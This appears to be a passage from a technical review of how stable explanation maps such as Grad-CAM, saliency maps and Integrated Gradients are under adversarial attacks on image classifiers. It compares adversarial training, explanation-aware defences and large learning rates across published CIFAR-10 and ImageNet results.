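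ROAD still tends to favor blurred maps. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) blurred the maps before the test. Blurring cannot add information about the network, but in most comparisons the blurred maps lowered accuracy further, so they looked more faithful. Blurring also tends to make maps more stable, so a method could score better on both faithfulness and stability without explaining anything better.

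Two related measures, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, use a single region of fixed size, such as the top 15% of pixels. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the class probability after removing the region, and should be large. Sufficiency is the drop after removing everything else, and should be small. The size has to be fixed because a map that highlights the whole image would score perfectly on both. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025), which applies the same idea to networks that classify graphs, combines the two scores with a harmonic mean, so a high score on one cannot make up for a score of zero on the other.

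Removal tests are unreliable when evidence is redundant. In the earlier example of max(1.00, 0.99), the saliency map highlights only the first pixel. That pixel is sufficient, since keeping it alone leaves the output at 1.00, but removing it lowers the output only to 0.99. After the perturbation, the map highlights only the second pixel, and the results are the same. The tests therefore don't show which map is better, even though the two maps are opposites.

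How a removal test is scored also matters. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) shows that some criteria average the error between the score changes a map predicts and those observed, while others measure the correlation between them. If a map's predicted changes are all double the observed ones, the correlation is perfect but the error is large.

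### Comparing classes and object masks

A map for "cat" should differ from a map for "dog" if the photograph shows both animals. A researcher can test this by computing both maps on the same image and measuring their overlap. Gu and Tresp found that Guided Backpropagation's maps cover nearly the same pixels for different classes, so the method fails this test when the objects are in different places. Similar maps can be correct when two classes share evidence, as "car" and "truck" may share wheels. Passing the test also doesn't show that the maps are right, since both may highlight the wrong regions.

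Another popular check is whether the map overlaps the object's outline or bounding box. The pointing game counts a map as correct if its highest value lies inside the box. A stricter version draws a box around the highlighted region and requires an intersection over union (IoU) above 0.5 with the annotated box. Both assume that the network uses the object. If a network has learned to recognise cows by the grass, a faithful map highlights the grass and fails both checks.

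A constant map can do well on this check. Nourelahi and colleagues cite an ImageNet result in which the same central blob, used for every image, reached about 52% on the stricter version. They therefore left out images whose object filled more than half the frame. On the remaining images, the two overlap scores were almost uncorrelated with deletion and insertion (correlations between −0.10 and 0.18).

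Agreement with human annotations can also improve without faithfulness improving as much. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) found that training networks to produce better explanations improved scores on a pixel-removal test in some settings, but less reliably than it improved the plausibility of the maps. Asking people whether a map is convincing, as Bhusal and colleagues did, has the same limitation.

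### When the label changes and the map does not

An attacker can change every predicted label and leave the maps almost unchanged. In Hahnemann and colleagues' explanation-preserving attacks on undefended networks, the correlation between clean and attacked Grad-CAM maps was 0.997. When the attacker did not try to preserve the maps, the correlation was 0.675.

When an attack changes the prediction but the map still highlights the object, Gu and Tresp conclude that the map has missed the cause, because an explanation of the new decision should show what in the image changed it. They acknowledge the opposite view, that such a map is working correctly.

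A coarse map can be correct both before and after a perturbation changes the label, as in the earlier case of a dog labelled as a wolf. Suppose two final feature maps are active only in the upper left, where the dog's head is. One is the evidence for "dog" and adds up to 5.0, and the other is the evidence for "wolf" and adds up to 4.9. The perturbation swaps the two values. The map for the predicted label shows 5.0 in the upper left before and after, and it is correct both times because the head is the evidence for each label. The network found a different kind of pattern there, but the map does not show this. Subtracting the "wolf" map from the "dog" map would reveal the change, since the difference goes from 0.1 to −0.1.

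Pixel removal can help decide between the two views. Gu and Tresp altered the pixels that each map ranked highest on attacked images and measured how often the network returned to the correct label. Altering the pixels ranked highest by their subtracted maps restored more accuracy than using the standard maps, which suggests the standard maps missed part of the cause. One can also undo the perturbation only inside the highlighted region. If this restores the original label more often than undoing it in an equally large region elsewhere, the map has marked a place where the attack worked.

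### Where the perturbation falls

Woods, Chen and Teuscher (2019) turned this idea into a general test in *Adversarial Explanations for Understanding Image Classification Decisions and Improved Neural Network Robustness*. They argue that if a map reliably explains a decision, an adversarial perturbation should mainly change the regions that the map highlights.

Woods and colleagues trained a network to find lung nodules in a set of 247 chest X-rays. For one X-ray, Grad-CAM highlighted the borders of the nodule, which looked like a sensible explanation. But the perturbation that changed the output did not coincide with the region highlighted by either Grad-CAM or LIME. They concluded that neither method reliably represents the main factors behind the output. They show only a visual comparison on a single X-ray, without measuring the overlap or including a control.

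Another flaw in the argument is that the pixels a decision rested on may not be the ones that would most easily change it. Suppose a classifier with two pixels answers "nodule" if $S=x_1-3x_2$ is positive. For the input (0.9, 0), the score is 0.9, all from the first pixel. The smallest perturbation that brings the score to zero, measured by Euclidean distance, is (−0.09, +0.27), which mostly changes the second pixel. A map of contributions correctly highlights only the first pixel, so it fails the test. The saliency map, with values of 1 and 3, passes because it measures sensitivity. If the attack instead limits the change to each pixel, both pixels change by the same amount, and the perturbation favours neither.

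The result also depends on the network. After Woods and colleagues trained the lung network to resist perturbations, successful attacks had to be much larger and were concentrated in fewer places. The original mismatch may therefore have come partly from the network's sensitivity to irrelevant pixels, which Grad-CAM does not measure.

On a robust ImageNet network, perturbations often still fell outside the regions that Grad-CAM highlighted. Woods and colleagues blame Grad-CAM's linear approximation of a nonlinear network. But these perturbations were meant to strengthen a chosen class, and often did so by adding features that the photograph lacked. In another of their examples, a perturbation towards "horse" added legs to a sandwich, and no map of the original photograph could have highlighted legs that were not in it.

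## Whether adversarial training makes both robust

The loss in adversarial training has no term for the explanation map, so any effect on the map is a by-product. Researchers first noticed that maps from adversarially trained networks looked better, and later tested whether they were harder to change.

### Clearer gradients

A saliency map from an ordinary network usually looks like scattered noise, while one from an adversarially trained network often shows parts of the object, as Tsipras and colleagues pointed out in 2019. Nourelahi and colleagues later compared ordinary and adversarially trained versions of five ImageNet architectures. Gradient-based maps located objects significantly better on the adversarially trained ones, but class activation maps did about equally well on both.

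Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, explained the effect with a linear classifier that chooses between two classes by the sign of $z\cdot x$. The shortest perturbation that changes the label goes straight to the boundary between the classes, and its length is

$$\rho(x)=\frac{|z\cdot x|}{\|z\|}=\|x\|\,|\cos\varphi| ,$$

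where φ is the angle between the image $x$ and the weights $z$. The gradient of the score is $z$ itself. The classifier is therefore most robust when its gradient points in the same direction as the image, or in exactly the opposite one. For the image (3, 4), the weights (3, 4) give a robustness of 5, and the weights (4, −2) give only 0.89.

For a network with logit $S$, Etmann and colleagues define the alignment between image and map as $|x\cdot\nabla S|/\|\nabla S\|$. In a deep network, alignment and robustness no longer have to be equal, because the constants in each layer also contribute to the logits. To test the connection, they trained networks with a penalty on the gradient of the loss, which makes a network more robust without training it on attacked images. As median robustness increased, median alignment rose on ImageNet, while on MNIST it rose and then levelled off. Across individual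 ImageNet images, however, the two had no visible correlation.

Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021), in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, compared saliency maps with gradients taken at the nearest point where the label changes. On CIFAR-10, the distance between the two was 59.9 for an ordinary network and 1.23 for a robust one. The distance would also shrink if robust training only made the gradients shorter. They prove that if the map changes slowly near the image, it is close to perpendicular to the decision boundary, but they do not prove that robust predictions make the map stable.

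A clearer map is not necessarily more stable. The linear classifier has the same gradient $z$ for every input, so no perturbation can change its map, even if the weights look like noise. Alignment compares a map with an image, while stability compares the maps before and after a perturbation. If both maps are within 10° of nearly the same image, they can differ by only about 20°. But if the cosine between each map and the image is 0.1, each map is 84° away from the image, and the two maps could differ by up to 168°. In Etmann and colleagues' ImageNet network, the product $x\cdot\nabla S$ was negative about as often as positive, so alignment was far too weak to guarantee stability.

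### Ordinary adversarial training and Grad-CAM

Hahnemann and colleagues tested stability directly by applying nine defences to their three ResNet20 networks and attacking both the labels and the Grad-CAM maps on CIFAR-10. They used six attacks: one prediction-only, one explanation-preserving, two prediction-preserving and two dual. In each pair, one attack aimed to turn the map into a square and the other had no target.

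Three of the defences are forms of adversarial training that ignore the map. Let $P(x)$ be the network's class probabilities, and let KL be the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The losses are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{PGD-AT:}\quad & -\log P_y(x')\\
\text{TRADES:}\quad & -\log P_y(x)+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P(x)\,\|\,P(x')\big)\\
\text{MART:}\quad & B(x',y)+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P(x)\,\|\,P(x')\big)\,\big(1-P_y(x)\big)
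\end{aligned}$$

PGD-AT is the method of Mądry and colleagues. TRADES trains on the clean image and penalises any difference between the clean and attacked predictions. MART uses a binary cross-entropy $B$ on the attacked image and weights the penalty more heavily where the network gives the correct label a low probability.

The table compares these methods with two defences designed for explanations, ATEX and CRC, which train on perturbed images that are not worst cases. The third column gives the lowest accuracy under any of the attacks that change the label. The last two columns give results under attacks that preserve the prediction.

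| Training | Clean accuracy | Lowest accuracy under attack | Maps close to the square | Average change in the map, no target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.9% | 0.0% | 99.8% | 0.329 |
| PGD-AT | 76.1% | 35.0% | 0.3% | 0.021 |
| TRADES | 79.8% | 31.2% | 0.3% | 0.023 |
| MART | 74.6% | 38.0% | 0.1% | 0.017 |
| ATEX | 87.8% | 2.6% | 30.8% | 0.098 |
| CRC | 77.2% | 1.3% | 38.4% | 0.175 |

Ordinary adversarial training almost eliminated the fooled maps, and Hahnemann and colleagues give the rate as 0% in their text. It also reduced the average change under the untargeted attack by at least 93%. The correlation between clean and attacked maps rose from −0.47 to between 0.86 and 0.89. A broken attack is unlikely to explain these results, because the same kind of attack still fooled over 98% of the maps on networks trained with two other defences.

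Adversarial training made both labels and explanation maps more robust on average, but labels remained much easier to attack. Even with MART, the network misclassified at least 62% of the test images under attack, so at most 38% can be robust in both label and explanation. The true share may be lower, because we can't tell from the averages how many maps moved past a given threshold.

The map averages also include images that do not belong in a test of explanation robustness. With PGD-AT, the prediction-preserving attack changed the network's prediction from wrong to right on about a fifth of the images. A cleaner test would use only images that the network classifies correctly before and after the attack.

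Hahnemann and colleagues leave open why adversarial training stabilises the maps. Part of the reason may be that ResNet20 ends with the layers that CAM requires, so its logits and its Grad-CAM maps come from the same final feature maps. Training that stops a perturbation from changing the logits therefore also limits some changes in the feature maps, but not changes that leave the logits as they were.

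### Adding the map to the training loss

Hahnemann and colleagues also extended each of the three methods with terms for the map. Let $M$ be the map of the network in training and $M_0$ the map of the original network. The additional terms are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{X-PGD-AT:}\quad & \lambda_1 D\big(M(x'),M_0(x)\big)\\
\text{X-TRADES:}\quad & \lambda_1 D\big(M(x),M_0(x)\big)+\lambda_2 D\big(M(x),M(x')\big)\\
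\text{X-MART:}\quad & \lambda_1 D\big(M(x'),M_0(x)\big)+\lambda_2 D\big(M(x),M(x')\big)\big(1-D(M(x),M_0(x))\big)
\end{aligned}$$

Unlike the penalty in RAR, the comparison with $M_0$ discourages the network from learning a constant map. For each of the six attacks, they trained a separate set of networks on images perturbed by that attack. The table shows results where the training and test attacks were the same:

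| Training | Prediction-preserving: maps close to the square | Prediction-preserving, no target: change in the map | Dual with square: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-PGD-AT | 99.9% | 0.303 | 26.0% |
| X-TRADES | 0.2% | 0.037 | 29.2% |
| X-MART | 69.2% | 0.098 | 29.5% |
| RAR | 98.3% | 0.294 | 28.5% |

Under the dual attack with the square, ordinary adversarial training kept between 31.5% and 38.0% accuracy, more than any of these methods, though the explanation-aware networks tended to have higher clean accuracy.

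X-PGD-AT and RAR barely protected the maps against prediction-preserving attacks, even though both methods train on such attacks. These attacks make the correct label more probable, so the attacked images are easier to classify than clean ones, and training on them does little to make the network resist a change of label. Any robustness must therefore come from the loss terms for the maps, and the search over settings found no weights for those terms that made them work in either method.

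X-TRADES shows that a network can have stable maps without robust labels. After training on prediction-preserving attacks with the square as the target, it had 88.1% clean accuracy, and only 0.2% of its maps came close to the square. The untargeted attack moved its maps by 0.040, about an eighth as much as in the undefended networks. But its accuracy was only 9.6% under the prediction-only attack and 2.9% under the explanation-preserving attack.

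Hahnemann and colleagues conclude that ordinary adversarial training is the better defence. It makes labels more robust and takes less computation, but the results for the maps are mixed. When X-TRADES was trained on prediction-only attacks, the untargeted prediction-preserving attack moved its maps by 0.013, compared with 0.023 for TRADES. Its accuracy under the explanation-preserving attack was 22.0%, compared with 31.2% for TRADES. The additional terms seem to have made the maps steadier but the labels less robust.

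The comparison is also uneven because the explanation-aware extensions used batches of 1,000 images, while ordinary adversarial training used batches of 128. Networks trained with the extensions therefore received about one eighth as many weight updates in each pass through the data. The search over learning rates may have made up for some of this difference, but poor results from the extensions could still partly reflect too little training.

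Each pass through the data took about six times as long with explanation-aware training as with the ordinary methods. The ordinary methods took 91 to 96 seconds per pass, while the extensions and RAR took 589 to 612 seconds. Most of the extra time went into generating the attacked images. ATEX took 757 seconds per pass and trained for 200 passes, or about 42 hours. PGD-AT needed only ten passes, or about 15 minutes.

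A defender may not need to know which explanation map an attacker will aim for. Hahnemann and colleagues trained networks on dual attacks that tried to highlight one half of the image, then tested them on attacks that tried to highlight the other half. At most 1.0% of the maps came close to the target, whichever half they used in training.

### Similar robust accuracy, different explanation loss

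Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Are Classification Robustness and Explanation Robustness Really Strongly Correlated?*, reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. Their attack perturbs one image to make its explanation map resemble another image's. The explanation loss is the squared distance between these two maps, and they count a higher loss after the attack as better explanation robustness. For CIFAR-10, they chose 150 images from ten clusters and attacked all 22,350 ordered pairs. Their main results use gradient × input, which multiplies each pixel's derivative by the pixel's value.

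They first varied the weight λ in TRADES from 0 to 10 on a small convolutional network. Robust accuracy rose from 0% to 34.9%. The loss after the attack rose from $6.2 \times 10^{-7}$ to $11.6 \times 10^{-7}$, but the loss before the attack also rose, from $10.4 \times 10^{-7}$ to $18.6 \times 10^{-7}$. The attack left 60% of the original loss at λ = 0 and 62% at λ = 10, so the maps were further apart but hardly more difficult to change.

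To separate the two kinds of robustness, Chen and colleagues designed a training method called SEP. It adds a term for the map to ordinary adversarial training:

$$L=-\log P_y(x')+\lambda\,\|M(x+\zeta)-M(x)\|^2$$

Here ζ is random noise. With a positive λ (SEP-pos), the term penalises changes in the map, and with a negative λ (SEP-neg), it rewards them. The table shows their results for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, with the ratio of the two losses added:

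| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Loss before attack | Loss after attack | After ÷ before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.3% | 0.0% | 14.0 | 6.1 | 0.44 |
| Adversarial | 67.2% | 29.1% | 32.0 | 21.9 | 0.68 |
| SEP-pos | 66.7% | 29.7% | 12.0 | 8.0 | 0.67 |
| SEP-neg | 39.2% | 29.3% | 70.2 | 36.3 | 0.52 |

The last three networks have almost the same robust accuracy but very different losses after the attack. Chen and colleagues conclude that classification robustness and explanation robustness are not strongly correlated.

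By Chen and colleagues' measure, however, SEP-neg is the most robust of the four networks, even though it was trained to have unstable maps. The attack removed 48% of its loss but only 33% of the loss for SEP-pos, which suggests that SEP-neg is less robust than SEP-pos. SEP-neg scores higher after the attack because its maps started nearly six times as far from their targets. Chen and colleagues also attribute the result to this larger initial distance, but they still count it as robustness.

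Chen and colleagues do not specify how they normalised the maps, so the larger distance could come from the maps' scale or their sparsity. If they used raw values, doubling every value would quadruple both losses and leave the ratio unchanged. If they divided each map by its sum, scale would not matter but sparsity would. Two maps that each spread their importance evenly over $k$ of $n$ pixels, with no highlighted pixels in common, have a mean squared difference of $2/(kn)$, so halving the number of highlighted pixels would double the loss.

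The size of the published losses suggests that each map was divided by its sum. The values in such a map average $1/n$. If they also vary by about that much, two unrelated maps should have a mean squared difference of between $1/n^2$ and $2/n^2$. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 1,024 pixels, this is $9.5 \times 10^{-7}$ to $19 \times 10^{-7}$, and ordinary networks had losses of $10.4 \times 10^{-7}$ and $14.0 \times 10^{-7}$ before the attack. The estimate also fits TinyImageNet, which has 4,096 pixels per image, but not ImageNet, so the normalisation remains uncertain. Sparsity would also fit the example maps, in which SEP-neg highlights the fewest pixels and SEP-pos the most.

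The same ratio can be calculated for ResNet18 on larger or harder datasets. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes, and TinyImageNet has 200.

| Dataset | Ordinary | Adversarial | SEP-pos | SEP-neg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.44 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.39 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| ImageNet | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.63 |

Neither version of SEP is consistently better. But adversarial training raised the ratio on all four datasets, though only slightly on ImageNet. In Chen and colleagues' own data, adversarial training therefore seems to make gradient-based maps somewhat harder to steer towards a target.

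Chen and colleagues' small convolutional network is an exception on CIFAR-10, where adversarial training lowered the ratio from 0.60 to 0.41. The order of SEP-pos and SEP-neg also reverses there, with ratios of 0.36 and 0.40. But Chen and colleagues report two different values, 6.9 and 6.2, for this network's loss after adversarial training and attack. With plain gradient maps, the ratio rises from 0.58 to 0.63. Some of their Fashion-MNIST accuracies cannot be correct if they were measured on the same images, because robust accuracy (74.0%) is higher than clean accuracy (62.9%).

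SEP does support a weaker claim, that robust accuracy alone does not determine how a network's maps respond to an attack. The two kinds of robustness could still be correlated, just as taller people tend to weigh more even though a diet can change weight without changing height. A training term that changes only a network's maps does not show what happens to them when its predictions become more robust. Comparing ordinary with adversarial training tests that more directly.

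### Sparser maps and worse output stability

Bhusal and colleagues found that adversarial training improved SSIM but worsened Relative Output Stability (ROS). They tested 1,000 images per dataset, using only images that all the networks they compared classified correctly. Their third dataset, ImageNette, contains ten easily distinguished classes from ImageNet.

Bhusal and colleagues used the Gini index to measure how sparse the maps were. The index is 0 if all pixels are equally important and close to 1 if a single pixel has all the importance. Adversarial training raised the index for saliency maps from 0.49 to 0.68 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.54 to 0.74 on Fashion-MNIST, but only from 0.51 to 0.53 on ImageNette.

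Steadier logits could account for the worse ROS, because the change in the logits is the denominator of ROS. If the relative change in the maps stayed the same, the whole increase could come from a change in the logits that was 9% smaller on CIFAR-10, 16% smaller on Fashion-MNIST and 5% smaller on ImageNette. If adversarial training halved the change in the logits on CIFAR-10, the relative change in the maps must have fallen by about 45%, making the maps much more stable.

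Such a reduction is likely. Nourelahi and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks are less confident, which implies smaller gaps between their logits. When the gap is smaller, the logits have to move less for the label to stay the same. Bhusal and colleagues do not report the change in the logits separately, so their results cannot confirm this explanation. The calculation is also approximate, because ROS takes the largest ratio among several perturbed inputs, which may come from a different input in each network.

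To reduce ROS, Bhusal and colleagues added a smoothing block to the network after its first convolutional or residual block:

$$A\ \longrightarrow\ A+\mathrm{Conv}_{1\times1}\big(G_\sigma(A)\big)$$

The filter $G_\sigma$ blurs each feature map in $A$ with a fixed 3 × 3 Gaussian kernel. A learned 1 × 1 convolution then mixes the blurred maps, and the block adds the result to the originals. The aim is to suppress sharp local fluctuations that would otherwise make the gradient change abruptly. Bhusal and colleagues trained the whole network adversarially with this block in place, and also tried a mean filter instead of the Gaussian one. The table gives ROS for saliency maps, where lower is better:

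| Dataset | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial, Gaussian filter | Adversarial, mean filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 | 12.16 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 | 2.59 |
| ImageNette | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 | 2.52 |

Smoothing removed more than half of the increase on Fashion-MNIST but almost none on CIFAR-10. It had little effect on robust accuracy, which was 53.9% on CIFAR-10 with the Gaussian filter and 54.3% without it. The maps stayed about as sparse, and in most comparisons they scored about as well or better on ROAD, the pixel-removal test.

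The two filters provide an accidental check on how much ROS varies between training runs. Bhusal and colleagues set the Gaussian's standard deviation from the width $W$ of the image:

$$\sigma=0.3\Big(\frac{W-1}{2}-1\Big)+0.8$$

This gives about 5 pixels for CIFAR-10 and 34 for ImageNette. A 3 × 3 kernel extends only one pixel from its centre, so all nine weights are nearly equal and the Gaussian filter is almost a mean filter. Even so, the two ImageNette networks differ by 0.25 in ROS, more than the 0.14 difference between ordinary and adversarial training. The ImageNette increase may therefore just be variation between training runs. On CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, the increase after adversarial training is several times the difference between the filters, so it is more likely to be real.

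Bhusal and colleagues also asked 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision to rate saliency maps for 20 images from Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. The students did not know which network had produced each map. They rated on a scale from 1 to 5 whether the map gave enough information to understand the decision and whether it made them trust the classification:

| | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial, Gaussian filter |
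|---|---|---|---|
| Enough information | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| Trust | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |
| Chosen as easiest to understand | 15% | 27% | 58% |

Adversarial training accounts for most of the improvement in the ratings. Smoothing raised trust by only 0.06 points, although most students preferred the smoothed maps when they saw all three side by side. The students did not compare maps of clean and perturbed images, so the study measures how convincing the maps look but does not test their stability.

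### How the results fit together

The three studies differ in nearly every choice that affects a robustness test:

| | Hahnemann and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Bhusal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map | Grad-CAM | mainly gradient × input | saliency map, Integrated Gradients |
| Perturbation | attacks with and without a target picture | attack towards another image's map | random noise, nearby inputs with the same label |
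| Measure | squared error between maps, closeness to target | squared distance to target | SSIM, map change divided by logit change |
| Images | CIFAR-10 | six datasets, including ImageNet | Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10, ImageNette |
| After adversarial training | far more stable | higher loss, usually a higher ratio too | better SSIM, worse ROS |

Much of the disagreement comes from using different measures. Dividing Chen and colleagues' loss by its starting value brings most of their results into line with those of Hahnemann and colleagues. Bhusal and colleagues' SSIM results also agree, although noise is a much weaker test than an attack and sparser maps can raise SSIM. Only the ROS results disagree, but ROS doesn't measure the steadiness of the maps alone. A network whose logits hardly move can have a high ROS even if its maps are steadier than before.

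The improvement is much larger in one study than in another, probably because they used different types of map. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training reduced the share of fooled Grad-CAM maps from 99.8% to 0.3% or less. For gradient × input on ResNet18, the attack still removed 32% of the loss after adversarial training, compared with 56% before. Grad-CAM depends on the same final feature maps as the logits, which adversarial training directly stabilises, whereas gradient × input depends on the slope of the logits, which adversarial training constrains only indirectly. The attacks and targets also differ, so testing this explanation would require comparing both types of map on the same networks.

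Appearance and stability do not improve together across map types either. Nourelahi and colleagues found that object localisation improved only for gradient-based maps, while Hahnemann and colleagues found the largest gain in stability for Grad-CAM. The two studies used different networks and images, but the contrast is another reason not to judge a map's stability by how clear it looks.

The strongest result, for Grad-CAM, comes from one small architecture and 32 × 32 pixel images. Hahnemann and colleagues expect it to hold for larger networks and datasets but did not test this because of the computation required. Evidence from larger images is much weaker. The network that Bhusal and colleagues adversarially trained on ImageNette had a robust accuracy of only 12.2%, so we can learn little about robust networks from its maps. In Chen and colleagues' ImageNet experiment, adversarial training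 raised robust accuracy from 0% to 19.4%, but the attack on the maps still removed 42% of the loss, compared with 45% for the ordinary network.

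## Training methods and guarantees aimed at explanations

Adversarial training stabilises Grad-CAM maps even though its loss doesn't include them. Other methods target map stability directly by adding a term to the loss, changing the optimiser's settings, or averaging over noisy copies of the image. Hahnemann and colleagues found that explanation-aware training was rarely worth the extra computation. Researchers should therefore compare any new method with plain adversarial training, under attacks on both the label and the map.

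### Penalising the change in Integrated Gradients

Jiefeng Chen and colleagues introduced robust attribution regularisation in 2019. Wang and Kong give its loss as

$$L=-\log P_y(x)+\lambda\max_{x'}\sum_i\big|IG_i(x\to x')\big|$$

where $IG(x\to x')$ stands for Integrated Gradients with the clean image, instead of a black one, as the baseline. Each training step works as follows:

1. Take a perturbed copy $x'$ of a training image.
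2. Compute Integrated Gradients along the straight line from $x$ to $x'$.
3. Adjust $x'$ within the budget to make the sum of the absolute attributions as large as possible.
4. Update the weights to lower the classification loss on the clean image plus λ times that sum.

The attributions add up to the change in the output, so the sum of their absolute values is at least the size of that change. The penalty therefore limits changes in the prediction as well as in the attribution map.

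The penalty also counts changes that cancel out in the output. In the earlier example, perturbing (1.00, 0.99) to (0.99, 1.00) leaves the maximum at 1.00. The first pixel is larger on the first half of the line between the two inputs and the second pixel is larger on the other half, so the attributions are −0.005 and 0.005, and the penalty is 0.01. But the map that a user sees, computed with a black baseline, changes by 2.00 in total, so the penalty can be tiny even when that map changes completely.

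IGR, a later method by Wang and Kong, compares the two maps directly. It trains on the attacked image with the KL term from TRADES and adds the penalty $\lambda\,(1-\cos(IG(x),IG(x')))$. Both maps use a black baseline or a similar one. In the max example, the cosine is 0, so the penalty is $\lambda$.

Wang and Kong attacked the maps of ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 for 200 steps while keeping the labels. The table shows how much of the clean map survived:

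| Training | Saliency map: top-1000 overlap | Integrated Gradients: top-1000 overlap | Integrated Gradients: Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| Robust attribution regularisation | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| TRADES | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| IGR | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.78 |

These maps have 3,072 values, so two unrelated maps would share about 33% of their top 1,000. The attack therefore reduced the overlap between the ordinary network's saliency maps to chance level. TRADES, which doesn't use the map in training, did almost as well as robust attribution regularisation. IGR did much better than both, but Wang and Kong don't report accuracies with these results, so its effect on accuracy is unclear. The attack used the gradient of each network's own maps, but its settings were the same for all four networks.

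### Steering the map towards a guide

*Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (EGAT), from March 2026, also specifies where the map should be. Write $G(x)$ for this guide. For each training image, EGAT does the following:

1. Run PGD against the label to get an attacked copy $x'$.
2. Compute the Grad-CAM maps of $x$ and $x'$.
3. Penalise differences between the two predictions and between the two maps.
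4. Penalise differences between the clean map and the guide.
5. Blend the image with another of the same class, and penalise a wrong label or a map that differs from the blend of the two images' maps.

With the published weights, the loss is

$$L=-\log P_y(x)+0.5\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P(x)\,\|\,P(x')\big)+0.2\,\|M(x)-M(x')\|_2\Big]+\mathrm{BCE}\big(M(x),G(x)\big)+R(x)$$

where BCE is the binary cross-entropy and $R$ contains the terms for blended images and a penalty that keeps the map sparse.

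The guide can be a hand-drawn mask around the object, but by default it is a greyscale copy of the photograph. The default saves annotation, but brightness is a poor substitute for importance. For a black dog in snow, the guide highlights the snow. A small perturbation also barely changes the greyscale copy, so a map that just reproduced the photograph would keep both map penalties low without explaining the prediction.

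The experiments used a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and two collections of photographs. VLCS has about 25,000 images in five classes, and Terra Incognita has about 11,000 images from wildlife cameras in ten classes. Each collection has four subsets. The main attack was PGD with ten steps and a budget of 0.02, or about 5/255. On average across the eight subsets, clean accuracy was 84.8% with ordinary training and 85.7% with EGAT. The other averages were:

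| Training | Accuracy under PGD | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 13.1% | 32.6 | 25.1 |
| EGAT without the guide | 58.1% | 37.4 | 28.2 |
| EGAT | 56.5% | 42.0 | 34.3 |

The guide did not make the labels more robust, and its effect on faithfulness was mixed. It improved comprehensiveness on four subsets and sufficiency on two. Nearly all the gain in robust accuracy came from the rest of the method, which includes training with PGD images. The comparison does not include plain PGD training or TRADES, so it cannot show whether the map terms helped.

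The evaluation also included three other attacks, but all four targeted the label and none was adapted to EGAT. The only evidence on maps under attack is a set of heatmaps for three photographs of dogs, in which EGAT's maps stayed on the dog. It is unknown whether its maps remain stable under an attack that preserves the prediction.

A theoretical argument accompanies the method. If the gradient cannot change faster than a constant κ allows, then for a perturbation of length $d$ the output changes by at most

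$$\|\nabla f(x)\|\,d+\frac{\kappa}{2}\,d^2 .$$

A more stable map therefore implies a more stable prediction when the map is the input gradient. By default, however, EGAT stabilises Grad-CAM, and a stable Grad-CAM map does not limit the input gradient in the same way.

One experiment used human masks and tested networks on clean photographs from sources they had not seen in training. On one source, the masks raised accuracy from 46.6% to 56.8%. Better guides can therefore help a network generalise, but this experiment did not include attacks.

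### Large learning rates

*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour, May 2026) proposes training with stochastic gradient descent at a learning rate just below the point where training diverges, without adding anything to the loss.

A large learning rate favours flat solutions, where small changes to the weights barely change the loss. Suppose the loss near a solution is $\tfrac{1}{2}hu^2$, where $u$ is a weight's distance from its best value and $h$ is the curvature. One step with learning rate η changes $u$ to $(1-\eta h)u$. If $h$ exceeds $2/\eta$, the distance grows with every step and training leaves the solution. Mehrpanah and colleagues raised η from 0.005 to 0.5 for ResNet50, which lowers the limit on $h$ from 400 to 4.

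Explanation maps depend on curvature with respect to the pixels, not the weights, but the two curvatures are connected. In the one-layer network $g(w\cdot x)$, the gradient is $g'x$ with respect to the weights and $g'w$ with respect to the pixels. A small $g'$ makes both gradients small, unless the weights grow enough to offset it.

The paper extends this to deep networks, but the proof has a gap. It compares upper limits on the curvature at two learning rates, and a smaller upper limit does not guarantee a smaller curvature. For example, the curvature could be 1 at the smaller learning rate, where the limit is 400, and 3 at the larger one, where the limit is 4. This example also satisfies the proof's assumption that curvature gets closer to its limit as the learning rate rises. The case for the method therefore depends on the experiments.

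Mehrpanah and colleagues attacked the maps of 500 images per network, measuring the distance between clean and attacked maps after scaling each to length one. This distance is 0 for maps that point in the same direction and 2 for opposite ones. The attack score also subtracts a small penalty for changes in the output. ImageNette results are for ResNet50 and CIFAR-10 results for ResNet18:

| Dataset and map | Ordinary learning rate | Large learning rate | Adversarial training |
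|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNette, plain gradient | 0.61 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| ImageNette, Integrated Gradients | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| ImageNette, Grad-CAM | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| CIFAR-10, plain gradient | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| CIFAR-10, Integrated Gradients | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| CIFAR-10, Grad-CAM | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

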